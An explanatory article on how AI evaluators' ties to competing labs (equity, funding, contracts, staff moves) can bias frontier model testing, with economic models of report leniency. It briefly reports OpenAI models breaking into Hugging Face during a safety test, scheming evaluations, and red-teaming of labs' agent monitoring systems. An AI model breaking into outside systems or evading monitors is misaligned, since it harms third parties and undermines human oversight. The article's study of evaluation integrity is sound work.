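# When AI model evaluators compete with the labs they test

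## Who tests frontier models and how competitors come to be involved

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies, known in the field as labs, develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Every lab tests its own models, and outside organisations and occasionally competing labs test them too. Some of these testers have a competing interest, meaning a financial, ownership, employment or business tie that gives them a stake in how the model, or a rival to it, fares. Such ties are hard to avoid because the people best able to test a frontier model have often helped to build one.

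### What an evaluation is for

A model evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice as empirical assessment of a system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. In the simplest case, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark, and a person or program grades the answers. The program is often another AI model. Other evaluations are open-ended, such as red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the model to do something it shouldn't.

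Recent models use tools and work through long tasks, so the evaluator also has to supply the software, tools and instructions around the model. OpenAI calls this setup the harness, and notes that it can change how a model uses its tools or recovers from a mistake. Settings such as reasoning effort can also affect results. For its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find the upper limit, but ran its tests for disallowed content at the lowest setting on offer because most people use the product that way. A model's score therefore depends partly on the harness and settings, and whoever chooses them has some influence over the result.

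Labs use the results to decide how to release a model. In that August update, OpenAI concluded that neither model it was launching reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and it applied the safeguards it already used for GPT-5.6. Results also go into risk reports, in which a lab describes what harm its models could do and how likely it thinks that harm is. Anthropic issued one in February 2026, and in May the non-profit METR published an outside review of the report's section on automated research.

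Parts of today's testing also grew out of efforts to market new models with coding and maths scores, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations still measure only performance and leave out problems such as how often a model introduces security holes into software. Governments have begun to base rules on evaluations. In September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets standards for "independent verification organizations" and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). The governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

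### The evaluators and who pays them

A lab's own staff test its models throughout development. They have the best access to the models, but also the most obvious incentive to reach favorable conclusions, because the lab pays them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against "self-confirmation" as one reason for using external testers.

Some of those outsiders are paid contractors. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors compensation, as direct payment or free use of its models, and some turn it down. Some assessors run their own tests on an early version of the model, some only review the lab's methods, and others are subject experts. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI invited a panel of experts to try their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses nothing, and to score how much it would help a novice. OpenAI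 states that no payment depends on the result. That removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable results, but a contractor who wants another contract still has a reason to please the lab.

Non-profits try to avoid this problem by refusing payment from the labs. METR, the best known of them, takes no compensation for its evaluations. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it doesn't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text by which labs meter the use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have provided them. METR uses the tokens for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they benefit the organisation beyond covering the cost of tests. Transluce,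 another non-profit, has a similar arrangement for its current work at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks.

Commercial testing firms charge their clients, which may be labs or businesses that buy from labs. EquiStamp sells evaluations, and Booz Allen tests AI systems for its customers. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, uses its own software platform for testing. A firm may both test models and sell products. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers' intentions) and also offers a product called Watcher.

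Some evaluators are government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Ten such institutes work together in an international network. Adan and colleagues reviewed the network's three published joint tests and found that the institutes leading each test were also the ones that ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but the published record shows no case of it running a model. Being a government body doesn't by itself give an institute the means to carry out a test.

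The remaining candidates are other labs, which fund themselves and already have the staff and hardware. A cross-lab test is one that a lab runs on a competing lab's model, and it is reciprocal when each lab tests the other's model.

### Why evaluators depend on the labs

Adan and colleagues set a demanding standard for calling an evaluation independent. The evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their equipment. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue the work over time. Very few organisations meet this standard for a frontier model. Even METR would fall short on one count, because the paper treats a provider's credits, which the provider can withdraw, as only partly under the evaluator's control.

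Part of the problem is that few people can test frontier models. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that lab employees are well suited to judging what models can do. Evaluators therefore recruit from the same pool as the labs, which pay extraordinary salaries. METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a frontier lab, as its founder Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, and pay at AI companies limits how fast it can grow. People also move between labs and evaluators. In 2026, an Anthropic employee left for METR, bringing knowledge METR could hardly have got otherwise and a connection to a company it tests. For reasons like this, some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing groups too close to the top companies.

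Access is probably the tighter constraint. An access level is how much of a model an evaluator can reach, from ordinary queries up to the training records and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and modify it. Anyone can query a released model as a customer, but only the lab can let someone test it before release or examine more than the public version exposes. Of the fifteen entries dated between March 2023 and September 2026 in METR's list of its evaluation reports, METR marks twelve as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights for anyone to download.

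When a lab can refuse testing, the evaluator has to consider whether the lab will invite it back. "You have to stay on their good side," the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's new laws, has heard the same from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts. The worry probably has some effect, though neither remark proves that anyone has softened a finding, and readers of a published report can't see what the evaluator left out.

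The money also comes from a small group of donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that runs benchmarks, lists its large donors in *Funders*. One grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, gave it about $26 million in the first ten months of 2026, including $22.7 million in a single October grant. Such philanthropy frees evaluators from relying on the labs for money, but it also means that a few donors' views, and any investments they hold, affect a large part of the field.

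Frontier models get too little testing. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release, when they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testing groups, and each group's use is capped, so they run out of queries before they have tested everything they want to. Tests are also getting more expensive. A client asked EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws in software. The firm's chief executive said that building it responsibly would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Even the larger projects are modest in size. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents Apollo's team at OpenAI as covering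 training, testing and internal use, but the team consists of six people for four months.

All this makes a competing lab look like a sensible tester. When OpenAI tested how dangerous its downloadable gpt-oss models could become if someone retrained them for harm, it asked outsiders to review its experiments rather than run their own. It reasoned that such work takes infrastructure and expertise not commonly found outside the major labs. By that reasoning, the organisations best able to repeat the experiments were OpenAI's competitors.

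### Four forms of rivalry

Competitors can enter an evaluation in four ways, and one evaluator can show more than one of them.

- A lab tests a competitor's model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did to each other in 2025.
- A competitor owns or funds the evaluator or its tests. OpenAI, for example, has faced scrutiny for helping to fund a prominent mathematics benchmark, as The Decoder reported.
- The evaluator or its founders build models of their own. Transluce, for instance, trains models to help people oversee other AI systems.
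- One evaluator works inside several competing labs, as METR has done at Anthropic and has agreed to do at OpenAI.

These ties differ a lot in strength. Transluce's oversight models hardly compete with anyone's chatbot, and the tie would matter far more if an evaluator's founders were raising money for their own frontier model. Ownership can also change quickly. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the sale had gone through, any other lab that let Goodfire examine its models would have been giving a competitor's subsidiary access to them.

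An evaluator that works for several rival labs need not compete with any of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the Frontier Risk Report, which METR's *Why donate?* describes as a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside these companies go rogue. Working with several labs lets METR compare them, which no lab can do for itself. It also means METR holds confidential information about four rivals and needs the goodwill of each.

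### From the 2025 exchange to embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a lab, in some cases close to an employee's. The idea went from proposal to signed agreements in a few months of 2026. The main events since the first reciprocal test were these:

- August 2025: OpenAI and Anthropic publish the results of safety tests that each ran on the other's models.
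- November 2025: OpenAI publishes an account of its work with outside testers, with excerpts from their contracts.
- March 2026: METR reports on three weeks that a staff member spent attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents.
- Summer 2026: OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the middle of a safety test. METR investigates.
- September 2026: Anthropic pledges to embed independent evaluators, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promises the same. That week Elon Musk suggests that American and Chinese labs review each other's models.
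- September 22, 2026: OpenAI sets out four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which Constantin describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).
- November 16, 2026: OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Safety researchers call the access narrower than Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

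## Finding the ownership, funding and staff ties between evaluators and competing labs

Anyone checking an evaluator for competing interests has to piece together information from funding announcements, tax returns, staff pages and the evaluator's voluntary disclosures. Large investments and grants are fairly easy to find this way, but job offers are nearly impossible to find because they aren't public unless someone discloses them.

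### How to map the ties

A search for ties can start with two lists. The first names the organisations and people behind the test: the evaluator, its founders, its parent company if it has one, and the staff who did the work. The second names the lab whose model they tested and every other company that stands to gain or lose from the result, including the lab's competitors, which are easy to forget. Bak-Coleman notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panelist's tie to a company as relevant if the company's product competes with one in the guideline. By the same rule, an evaluator's tie to any rival lab is relevant.

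The next job is to look for six kinds of tie between the testers and those companies.

| Tie | Where it shows up | What the record usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Equity, in either direction | Funding announcements by the evaluator, the lab and other investors; filings by listed companies; public share registers, as in Britain | How much each investor put in, and whether it has sold since |
| Donors | Evaluators' funding pages; grantmakers' databases; tax returns of US charities and foundations | Individual donors' names, and what the donors themselves invest in |
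| Customers | Labs' reports on new models, which credit outside testers; press releases | Prices, and how much of the evaluator's income comes from one lab |
| Products sold | The evaluator's own website | Who buys them |
| Founders' other ventures | Biographies and company registers | Advisory roles and small personal holdings |
| Past and pending jobs | Staff pages, personal websites, contributor lists in labs' reports | Short consulting jobs, and job talks in progress |

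US charities must publish an annual tax return naming their directors and best-paid staff, but the public copy usually omits donors. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so it often helps to search foundations' returns for grants to the evaluator. The returns can appear more than a year after a grant is made. Most private American companies publish no list of shareholders. A press release may be the only evidence of an investment, and companies rarely issue one when an investor sells.

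The dates of each tie also matter, because disclosure rules cover different periods. The journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independent testing, covers only whether staff work for the lab or a direct competitor at the time of the test. Bak-Coleman considers this a glaring gap.

METR's conflict policy, quoted in Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), has a sensible test for which ties matter. Staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

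Anyone recording these ties should list separately any evidence that a tie influenced an evaluation. An announced investment proves that a tie exists, but proving influence would require evidence that a result changed, such as a finding that the evaluator cut after an investor complained, or a score that other testers can't reproduce. Bias is unlikely to be detectable statistically because there are so few evaluations of frontier models, so the evidence mostly has to come from individual cases.

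### Goodfire, step by step

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

Goodfire's equity tie to a competing lab takes minutes to find. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in a $50 million round led by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Goodfire announced the deal on April 17, 2025, six months after raising its first $7 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a research reason for the investment, saying that interpretability is among the best bets for making AI systems understandable and steerable.

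Menlo Ventures, which led Goodfire's Series A, describes Anthropic's stake in *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* as Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. Menlo had already backed Goodfire at the seed stage through its Anthology Fund, which it leads together with Anthropic, and the partner behind the new deal joined Goodfire's board. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's indirect tie through Menlo may matter more than its own shares, because a board member normally sees a company's plans and accounts, while a small shareholder often doesn't.

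Goodfire is a company with shareholders, so it has no donors to trace. Its customer tie is to OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training runs, and that their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, so Goodfire is probably being paid unless it declined.

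Goodfire also sells the platform it will use at OpenAI, which was launched under the name Ember and lets users inspect and adjust the inside of a model. If the platform catches a problem in a frontier training run, that will help Goodfire sell it. Some critics say Goodfire uses interpretability to make models more capable, and people who know its work reply that this is only part of what it does.

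Some of Goodfire's team came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and two co-founders of Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, later moved to Goodfire. There is no public record of a pending job offer, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire is similar to one.

It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic still holds its Goodfire shares, how many it bought, or whether they gave it any control over Goodfire or right to information. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, which would have reduced Anthropic's percentage unless Anthropic bought more shares. At the price OpenAI reportedly considered, each 1% of Goodfire would be worth over $50 million, which is little money for Anthropic. It matters more whether anything Goodfire learns about OpenAI's training could reach Anthropic, through the shareholding or through Menlo. OpenAI's protocols for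 embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so OpenAI may already have the answers, but readers of Goodfire's published findings will need them too. The assessment is only weeks old, and nothing so far suggests that Anthropic has influenced it.

### Labs that own or fund the test

In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale sells training data to AI developers and runs the SEAL leaderboards, which rank frontier models on private sets of questions. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board. Scale said that it remained independent and would keep protecting its customers' data. Reuters reported that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to leave anyway, and OpenAI wound down its work with the firm. Those labs had more to fear from leaks than from unfair rankings,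 since a lab's orders for training data reveal what it is working on. Meta now has a reason to want its models to do well on SEAL, but the stake isn't evidence that any ranking changed.

OpenAI went further with Promptfoo and bought the whole company. Promptfoo makes a popular open-source tool that runs the same tests on many companies' models and can attack them automatically to find weaknesses. Anthropic had used it in a course on testing prompts. When OpenAI announced the purchase in March 2026, Promptfoo promised that the tool would stay open source and keep working with other companies' models. The code is public, so users can check whether it treats those models fairly, but they can't as easily check what happens on Promptfoo's servers, where some of the automated attacks have run by default. An evaluator testing another lab's unreleased model should turn off the attacks that run on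 those servers or find out who can read the logs.

Hugging Face may soon need the same scrutiny. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluation work. Google and Amazon invested in Hugging Face's $235 million funding round in 2023. Both also own shares in Anthropic and build models that compete with Anthropic's. If the talks succeed, two of the evaluator's investors will have reasons to want Anthropic to do well and reasons to want it to do badly.

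A lab can also gain an advantage by paying for a benchmark. Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard original mathematics problems, in November 2024. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with under 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had supported the project, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of it for the first time. Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu apologised in January 2025. He said that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

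Epoch then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was holding back. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. The evidence here goes beyond a tie because the contract changed what Epoch told the public and when, but there is no similar evidence that it changed Epoch's scoring. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it published a score of around 10%, well below the figure OpenAI had announced. The two tests used different versions of the model and different sets of problems, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI's score was wrong. But Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed its funder. Even with honest scoring, OpenAI had an advantage over other labs because it had access to the problems.

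### Evaluators that also build models

François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, in 2024. In January 2025 they announced Ndea, a company that aims to build general AI by combining deep learning with program synthesis, which searches for a short program that solves a problem. ARC Prize has its own president, Greg Kamradt, but its founders also started a company trying to build AI that can pass such tests.

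This gives them little reason to tamper with a competitor's score, and a false score would be easy to expose if the lab disputed it. Their influence over the test's design is a more realistic concern. Chollet has argued for years that making language models larger won't by itself produce general intelligence, and Ndea is a bet on that view. ARC-AGI tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for such models. Someone can design a test this way out of honest conviction and still benefit commercially. The labs' rising scores on successive versions suggest that the design hasn't kept their models from succeeding.

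Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese institute, develops the Intern family of models and runs OpenCompass, which ranks them alongside models from other Chinese and foreign developers. In July 2025 it also published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI for managing severe AI risks, and tested models from a range of companies for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. A reader can find this tie without checking a company register, because the institute's name is on both the models and the tests. The reader can then set aside the Intern models' rankings and check whether outsiders get similar results for the other models.

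### Evaluators that sell to the labs

Other data suppliers besides Scale also rank their customers' models. Mercor hires lawyers, bankers, doctors and other professionals to produce training material for labs including OpenAI and Anthropic, and publishes a benchmark called APEX that covers similar professional work. Surge AI, another large supplier of training data, publishes model comparisons.

A firm that both sells training data and ranks models can favor a customer without meaning to. Suppose it pays lawyers to write practice problems for one lab, then asks the same lawyers to write a legal benchmark. The lab's model will have trained on problems that share the benchmark's style and its standard for a good answer, so it may score higher than an equally capable model from a lab that bought its data elsewhere. The leaderboard also advertises the firm's data, because a lab can see from a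 low score which data to buy next. To judge such a ranking, a reader needs to know whether the firm sells training data on the same subject, and to which of the ranked labs. Firms seldom publish a full customer list, but labs and suppliers sometimes name each other in press releases.

Accenture's position is harder to judge. The consultancy helps businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it set up a joint business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. It is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). On September 18, 2026, Anthropic named Accenture its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over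 five years to build capacity for embedded evaluation.

Anthropic presents Accenture's business experience as an advantage, since the firm knows how companies use AI. Anthropic will fund the evaluation directly, but said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither exists yet.

Four weeks later Anthropic said that an independent evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates, or depend on it financially or operationally. Even if all of Anthropic's planned $1 billion went to Accenture, it would amount to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. By that measure Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic, but the team doing the evaluation and the managers whose careers rest on the partnership may depend on it much more. Accenture also has a partnership with OpenAI, so it doesn't need Anthropic to beat other labs, but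 it would still find it awkward to tell clients that a product it had sold them was unsafe.

### Past and pending jobs

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. One team member had discussed joining Anthropic and turned down its job offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Bak-Coleman points out that METR could still answer "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. A reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed the offer.

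METR handled this better than the standard required. Still, a colleague who reviews the work can check the analysis but can't easily spot a question that the conflicted person chose not to ask in an interview. Timing also matters, since an offer declined in the first week is less worrying than one still open while the team was writing its conclusions.

There is no sign that the offer changed METR's conclusions. Anthropic did shape the published report through its contractual right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic would have had this influence even if nobody at METR had ever spoken to it about a job.

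Past jobs are easier to find. Bak-Coleman gives two examples from public pages:

- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and appears as a contributor in its published safety report on GPT-4o. Hewitt later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't include the earlier job.

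Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding in either example that changed because of the tie. A former employee might go easy on old colleagues, or be unusually hard on them after leaving over a disagreement. Former staff may also still own shares, which readers can't learn from a biography, so an evaluator should ask its staff directly about equity as well as past employers.

Labs check for some of these ties themselves. Under Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI must approve any Transluce staff who work on its premises and can screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a strong incentive to look for ties to its competitors, but less incentive to turn away someone who hopes to work for OpenAI. Readers therefore need the evaluator to check whether its staff are seeking jobs there.

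### Shared donors and social circles

A broader criticism is that money and staff connect the evaluators to the labs. Bak-Coleman traced these connections for the AI Evaluator Forum, the group of twelve organisations that publishes AEF-1. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member organisation, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

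The funding ties are easy to confirm. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also took part. METR lists among its supporters Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn helped to start and largely finances. Moskovitz is a main donor to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of Epoch AI. In 2022 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

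METR bans gifts from lab employees but not from people who only invest in the labs, and these investors may have far more money at stake than a typical employee. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, which would remove much of the personal profit motive. Bak-Coleman argues that the ties still matter for public trust, and asks how people would feel if oil companies and their evaluators had similar connections.

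None of this shows that a donor has changed a report, and most of these donors are several steps away from the people running the tests. Shared beliefs may influence evaluators more than money does. People who move in the same circles tend to worry about the same dangers and may design their tests around them. Criticism also comes from within those circles. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a member of the AI safety community, argues that evaluations have ended up helping AI companies. Bak-Coleman, by contrast, regards predictions that AI will destroy humanity as crank claims, and distrusts the evaluators partly because such fears contributed to their founding.

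METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). It also works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors, because an auditor who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally count as conflicted.

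Evaluators and their defenders answer that experts without ties are rare, since evaluators and labs hire from the same small pool. Some add that people often disagree with their friends and former housemates, so critics should judge what an evaluator does. METR's record gives this some support, since it and the non-profit Redwood Research publicly reported weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny. The shortage of experts is a good reason to let people with past ties take part, but not to leave those ties out of the report, since disclosing them takes a few lines and no extra staff. If everyone with social ties were excluded, the work might also go to firms such as Accenture, which do far more business with the labs.

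## Predicting whether a tie leads to overstated or understated risk

An evaluator that needs a lab's goodwill has a reason to understate the danger of the lab's model, while a competing lab has a reason to exaggerate it. The simple economic calculations below help show how strong each incentive is and what can reverse it. They use hypothetical figures and treat evaluators as if they cared only about their own gain. This is unfair to most evaluators, but it shows how much pressure an honest one has to resist.

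### Evaluators that need to be invited back

Suppose an evaluator finds something embarrassing in a lab's model. A frank report would raise the chance that the lab drops the evaluator by 20 percentage points, and future work with the lab is worth $5 million, so frankness costs $1 million on average. Softening the report is risky too, because someone may later expose the omission. If the chance of exposure is 5% and exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million in lost work and donations, softening costs $500,000 on average. Softening is the more profitable choice. In general it pays when:

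*added chance of losing the lab × value of future work > chance of exposure × cost of exposure*

With these figures, honesty becomes more profitable once the chance of exposure passes 10%. That level is quite achievable for a released model, since anyone can rerun a published test. It's much harder to reach with embedded evaluators, because nobody else sees what they saw.

Future work with a lab can be valuable for the access it brings rather than for money, as it is for METR. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* describes evaluators as the labs' subordinates because they depend on that access. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* also warns that many assessors are small and so can easily come to depend on the companies they assess. For example, losing a $5 million contract might force a small testing firm to lay off half its staff.

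Economists have studied the same trade-off in credit ratings, where bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that weighs its fee against the harm to its reputation if a highly rated investment defaults. The agency inflates ratings more when the client is large or returns often, when more investors take ratings at face value, and when failures are less likely to expose it. All these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. There are only a few labs, few readers can check a safety report, and a dangerous flaw may go years without causing a disaster. More accurate methods don't reliably help, because they raise the agency's profit from an inflated rating as well as the chance of getting caught.

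The calculation assumes that the lab can drop a critical evaluator with little harm to itself. A lab that has publicly promised outside testing would look bad if it did so, which lowers the 20-point figure. The figure is also lower if the evaluator has several labs as clients, unless the frank report puts off the other labs too.

### Rivals that test each other

A lab that tests a competitor's model only once has the opposite incentive, because exaggerating the model's flaws may lead some customers to switch. How much the tester gains depends on the number of large labs. With two, most of the customers who leave go to the tester, but with ten, most go elsewhere. The tester also has to expect its competitor to dispute the findings.

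Reciprocal testing changes the incentive because each lab will be graded in return. Suppose two labs test each other every year, and each writes either a lenient report or a harsh one. If both are lenient, each gains M compared with a year when both are harsh. A lab that writes a harsh report while its competitor is lenient gains an extra G that year. The competitor then retaliates with harsh reports every year after that, the first lab does the same, and both lose M each year.

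Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with the present one. The round after that has weight d², and so on. Retaliation therefore costs dM + d²M + d³M and so on, which adds up to dM/(1−d). Mutual leniency holds if the one-off gain from harshness is no larger than this cost:

*G ≤ dM/(1−d)*

Suppose G = 3 and M = 1. If d is 0.8, the loss from retaliation is 0.8/0.2 = 4, which exceeds the gain of 3 from a harsh report, so leniency holds. If d is 0.7, the loss is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, which is less than the gain, so leniency breaks down. The threshold is d = 0.75.

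The weight d reflects both the lab's patience and the chance of another round. Even a perfectly patient lab would have a d of only 0.7 if it saw a 30% chance each year that the exchange would end. If both labs know which round is last, neither can earn future leniency by being lenient in that round. That removes the reason to be lenient in the round before, and so on back to the first. A one-off exchange should therefore produce harsher reports than an annual one, unless the labs expect to repeat it.

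Retaliation also has to last long enough to deter. With d at 0.8, the labs would have to retaliate for seven rounds to outweigh a gain of 3, and it is hard to imagine a lab retaliating for seven years. One round is enough to deter a lab when the gain is 0.5. The condition shows only that leniency can last. Two labs that are always harsh are also in a stable arrangement, as long as neither gains by becoming lenient alone.

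The most doubtful assumption is that each lab can tell an unfairly harsh report from an accurate report on a bad model. If it can't, it may retaliate against an honest report of a serious flaw, so even an evaluator with no wish to collude has a reason to understate the flaws it finds.

The leading labs may soon deal with each other more regularly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. A permanent body would raise d, which would make leniency easier to sustain unless the testers answered to someone other than the labs.

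Labs also share a reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry. That gives labs a reason both to keep each other's flaws out of the news and to get them fixed. These incentives favor reports that are blunter in private than in public.

### Choosing among honest evaluators

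A lab can make its model look safer than it is even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model's true safety score is 70, where higher is safer. Several evaluators measure it without bias but with random errors, so their scores average 70 with a standard deviation of 5. The lab sees all the scores and publishes only the highest.

| Evaluators tried | Average of the best score | Chance that the best score is 75 or more |
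|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 16% |
| 2 | 72.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 74.2 | 40% |
| 5 | 75.8 | 58% |

If a customer or regulator required a score of 75, a model that should fail would pass 40% of the time with three evaluators.

These numbers assume that the errors follow a bell curve and are independent. Evaluators that use the same benchmark or harness tend to make the same errors, so the lab gains less by choosing among them. If all three evaluators share half of the error variance, the best score averages about 73. The numbers also assume that the lab sees the scores before it chooses one and can withhold the others. A lab that picks one evaluator at random and publishes the score regardless gets no advantage.

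Picking an evaluator in advance can still help a lab that knows which ones are strict, and a strict evaluator may never get hired even if it is honest. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, analyses how a product's owner chooses among certifiers that differ in how sympathetic they are to the owner compared with the product's users.

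More competition among evaluators can make matters worse. Bolton and colleagues find that two rating agencies can serve investors worse than one, even though two ratings contain more information, because the issuer has more chances to shop for a favorable rating. *Credit Rating and Competition* (Camanho, Deb and Liu, 2010) also finds more ratings inflation under competition than under monopoly. Some real-world evidence supports this, since corporate bond ratings got worse as the agency Fitch became a more serious competitor to its larger rivals.

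Bolton and colleagues' remedy has two main parts: issuers pay before they see the rating, and the agency must disclose every rating it produces. Advance payment removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but the remedy also needs disclosure because issuers could still shop for a better one. An agency with a guaranteed fee may put in less effort, so someone may have to oversee its methods. OpenAI's promise that no payment depends on the result resembles advance payment, but a reader still needs to know how many evaluators tested the model and whether any of their results remain unpublished.

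Evaluators may not want to reveal this either. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) explains why certifiers often keep the names of failed applicants secret. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, so a certifier that competes for their business has a reason to offer secrecy.

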